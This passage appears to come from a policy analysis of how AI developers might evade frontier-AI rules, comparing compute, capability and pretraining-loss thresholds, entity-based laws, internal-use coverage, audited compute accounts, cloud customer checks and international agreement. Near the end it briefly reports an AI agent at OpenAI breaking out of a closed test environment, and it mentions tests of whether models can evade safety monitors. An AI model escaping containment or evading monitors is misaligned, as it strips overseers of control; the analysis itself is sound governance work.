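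A fixed capability threshold therefore covers more and more models, including cheap ones from small companies, while a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. The capability threshold leaves less room for arbitrage, but it could burden many developers whose models add little danger to what is already available. Kinniment and colleagues also find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which leaves more to the tester's judgement.

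### The debate over pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed pre-training loss as a metric that falls between compute and capability tests. A developer can measure it before the model is finished, and unlike compute, it reflects how well the model has learned. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss.

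On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

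A loss limit can catch models that developers keep below a compute threshold. If Larch found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, it might avoid a compute threshold but would still reach the loss limit. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity much better than compute alone, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that a limit based on it would be easy to game and would miss reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 illustrate the second point, since their losses are almost equal but their capability scores differ widely. Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, about 0.88 against 0.90, but a capability score of only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit between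 the two loss figures would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also worries that a loss limit would give developers a reason to pre-train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. This would be displacement from one phase of training to another. Lorica highlights a related point from Anthropic, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

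Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models improved about half as fast as the best open models, even at the same perplexity, which gives an idea of the size of this gap. If leading closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers subject to a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning than the open-weight developers did.

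*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the gaming objection with a deliberately silly example. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a new training method that a company adopted for good reasons and that also made its loss look worse.

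Larsen and colleagues add that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place. If the limit were later relaxed or one company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump. They still favour the proposal, provided a competent third party settles disputes, because a temporary delay is valuable and the companies could improve the standard later. They would also limit research into better pre-training methods.

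Caputo (2025) warned that rules built on the growth of pre-training would become less effective as that growth ended. The warning now looks premature, because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before. Kaplan's comparison supports a narrower warning, that pre-training still matters but no longer identifies the most capable models on its own.

Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit with three measures: the finished model's score on a general capability index, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The proposal would close the gap that reinforcement learning opens, but it would bring back the problem of who runs the tests.

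### Rules for companies instead of models

Under any of these designs, a company can argue about how to classify a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. If Larch were large enough, such a law could require it to manage the risks of all its work. Distilling its flagship, calling a release a preview or keeping a model in-house would not change that obligation, because the law would apply to the company.

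California and New York have adopted only half of this design. A company's revenue determines how heavy its duties are, but it has no duties unless it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. Neither law would cover a company with $50 billion in revenue that reached the frontier with less compute.

A revenue threshold also gives companies a reason to split. Suppose Larch earns $700 million a year, of which $300 million comes from a consumer app. It sells the app to an independent buyer, which then pays $50 million a year to use the model. Larch now earns $450 million and falls below the $500 million threshold, although the same people still use the same model. The affiliate clauses in both laws block the easier route of splitting the company while keeping control of both businesses.

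Few companies would sell a business to avoid perhaps $20 million in compliance costs. The evidence on French firms and American banks suggests that the incentive to avoid a rule matters most near its threshold, although the Finnish study also found fewer firms than expected well above it.

Small companies with capable models are a bigger problem for a revenue test, which could exempt them for years. For example, Magic's model, trained in a run that cost $4 million, beat every open base model the company tested.

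Spending tests can cover companies that rely on investors' money. According to CSIS, Michigan's pending bill H.B. 4668 would cover a model if its developer spent more than $5 million on computing to develop it and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind. Magic's $4 million run would still fall below the $5 million threshold.

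Defenders of entity-based rules can reply that the largest developers have the most computing power and use their models most extensively internally, so a law that covers them well covers much of the risk. Officials could designate smaller developers that are exceptions. This argument is reasonable but untested, because neither the EU nor California has a purely entity-based safety law.

### Covering internal use

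If duties begin only at release, a developer can postpone them by delaying the launch. California requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of using their own frontier models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before companies deploy them internally. Under either design, some oversight applies even if the developer delays the launch.

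The new boundary is between using a model and working on it. Engineers may test an unfinished model by asking it to write code and may keep the code if it is good, which makes it hard to say when the company began using the model. Amodei's proposed waiting period would start when training ends, which is easier to date, but a developer can continue training the same model for months.

Verification is the main weakness, because outsiders rarely know what a company's staff are doing with an unreleased model. Officials could place evaluators inside the company, but evaluators might leak trade secrets. Amodei and Kaplan both support embedded auditors, so at least one leading developer does not consider that risk too great.

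The case for this design rests on reasoning alone. California's duties have applied for less than a year, and the reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the duties have changed any company's behaviour.

### Audited compute accounts

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check what a company does internally. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which model it involved and how many chip-hours it took. It would separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else, such as serving customers and watching for misuse. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish each category's share of chip time, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

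In their example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capability research, while a company that has agreed to slow down spends 20% on it and 51% on serving customers. The accounts would cover all of a company's models, including small and unreleased ones, and any training abroad that the company records. Honest accounts would therefore weaken several kinds of displacement at once, but only at companies the scheme covers.

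Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could reliably verify a slowdown if companies were determined to get around it. They estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then, but the system is only a proposal and the figure does not come from a trial. If the 6% is a share of total compute, a company that reported spending 20% on capability research could be spending 26%. An audit that accurate could confirm a cut from 66% to 20% but not one from 66% to 62%.

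Two of the most worrying weak points in a limit on capability research are compute obtained from outside the company and mislabeled research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses the second. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not shift its compute to safety research or to customers without exceeding its limit. Exceptions would allow such shifts, but each one gives companies a reason to relabel their work.

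Mislabelling would be evasion rather than arbitrage if the accounts were legally binding. Dean and Larsen therefore propose putting the accounts first into the safety frameworks that California requires, and later into a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial disclosures.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks must identify their customers, and cloud companies could do the same before renting out enough chips to train a large model. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required operators of computing clusters to make such checks. CSIS reports that EU legislators, even those who wanted the strictest rules, never considered duties on compute providers.

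A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can help officials detect a developer that understates its compute and alert them to a large model before release. These checks do little against a customer that openly trains with 9 × 10^25 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26, because that customer has broken no rule.

Customer checks can apply to training abroad if the provider depends on the country that makes the rule. The American rule of November 2026 uses chip licences to require foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers. The earlier rentals in Malaysia are good evidence that export controls without such checks leave a gap. It is too early to know how well the new rule closes it.

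Cloud providers' checks on their customers miss developers that own their data centres. A customer could also split a training run among several providers, each of which would see only part of it, or rent from a provider in a country outside the scheme. Defenders reply that providers could report to a single office, which would add up the parts. That office would then hold records on many businesses that train nothing dangerous, and providers would have to tell their customers about this.

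### Agreement among countries

Training abroad to avoid a rule helps a developer only if the other country's rule is lighter, so a common rule would remove the reason to move. It would also stop developers from avoiding duties by choosing their first customers in a country with weaker rules. Houston and colleagues found that bank lending flowed from strictly regulated countries to lightly regulated ones, which supports the premise that developers move to find lighter rules. Data centres are much harder to move than money, so the effect on AI training may be weaker.

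Governments agree on more than their public disputes suggest. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the commitments that 20 companies made in Seoul in 2024. All of them call for developers to write a safety framework, publish some of it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS attributes the similarity mainly to the same experts, companies and campaigners taking part in each process, and notes that the Global South was absent.

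The frameworks differ in which models and developers they cover, and this matters more for arbitrage than differences in their duties. Similar duties do little to prevent arbitrage when a model can be above the EU's compute threshold and below California's.

Any agreement also leaves some countries outside, and each new member makes the remaining outsiders more attractive to developers that want lighter rules. Supporters reply that members can use their control of chips and customers to put pressure on outsiders, as the US government did when it made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms. This would work less well on China, which has its own chip industry and a large home market. An agreement without China would leave out most of the strongest open-weight developers.

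Companies face a similar problem. Constantin reports that an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment in September. The company suspended work on its strongest models in response, and later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants shared limits so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

### The designs compared

The table shows how well each design would work as the only change to Country A's law, assuming that officials enforce it. "Stops" means that developers no longer gain anything from the shift, and "weakens" means that they gain less or that fewer of them gain. Real laws combine designs, as the EU does with the first three.

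| Design | Training abroad | Open weights | API-only, restricted or internal use | Staying below a compute threshold | Main basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties tied to sale | Stops | Weakens | Weakens | Does not touch | Legal texts and case reports |
| Cumulative counting | Does not touch | Does not touch | Does not touch | Weakens | Legal texts and technical experiments |
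| Presumption with power to designate | Does not touch | Does not touch | Does not touch | Weakens | Legal texts and reasoning |
| Capability tests | Does not touch | Does not touch | Does not touch | Weakens | Technical evidence and reasoning |
| Entity-based rule | Weakens | Weakens | Stops | Weakens | Data from other industries and reasoning |
| Coverage of internal use | Does not touch | Weakens | Stops | Does not touch | Reasoning |
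| Cloud customer checks | Weakens | Does not touch | Weakens | Does not touch | Case reports on chip rental and reasoning |
| Agreement among countries | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Does not touch | Data on bank lending and reasoning |

An entity-based rule with a revenue threshold reduces the shift to open weights but does not stop it. A large company that publishes a model keeps its company-wide duties, so publishing gives it no regulatory advantage. But a developer that gives its models away earns less than one that sells them, so an investor-funded start-up that publishes all its models could stay below a $500 million revenue threshold for years while millions of people used them. A spending threshold would narrow this gap.

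Covering internal use weakens the same shift for a different reason. Nobody can take back published weights, so a duty that begins at publication comes too late to change what people can download. If the duty begins when staff first use the model, the developer must assess the risks while it still holds the only copy. This does not help with developers beyond the law's reach or with weights already published.
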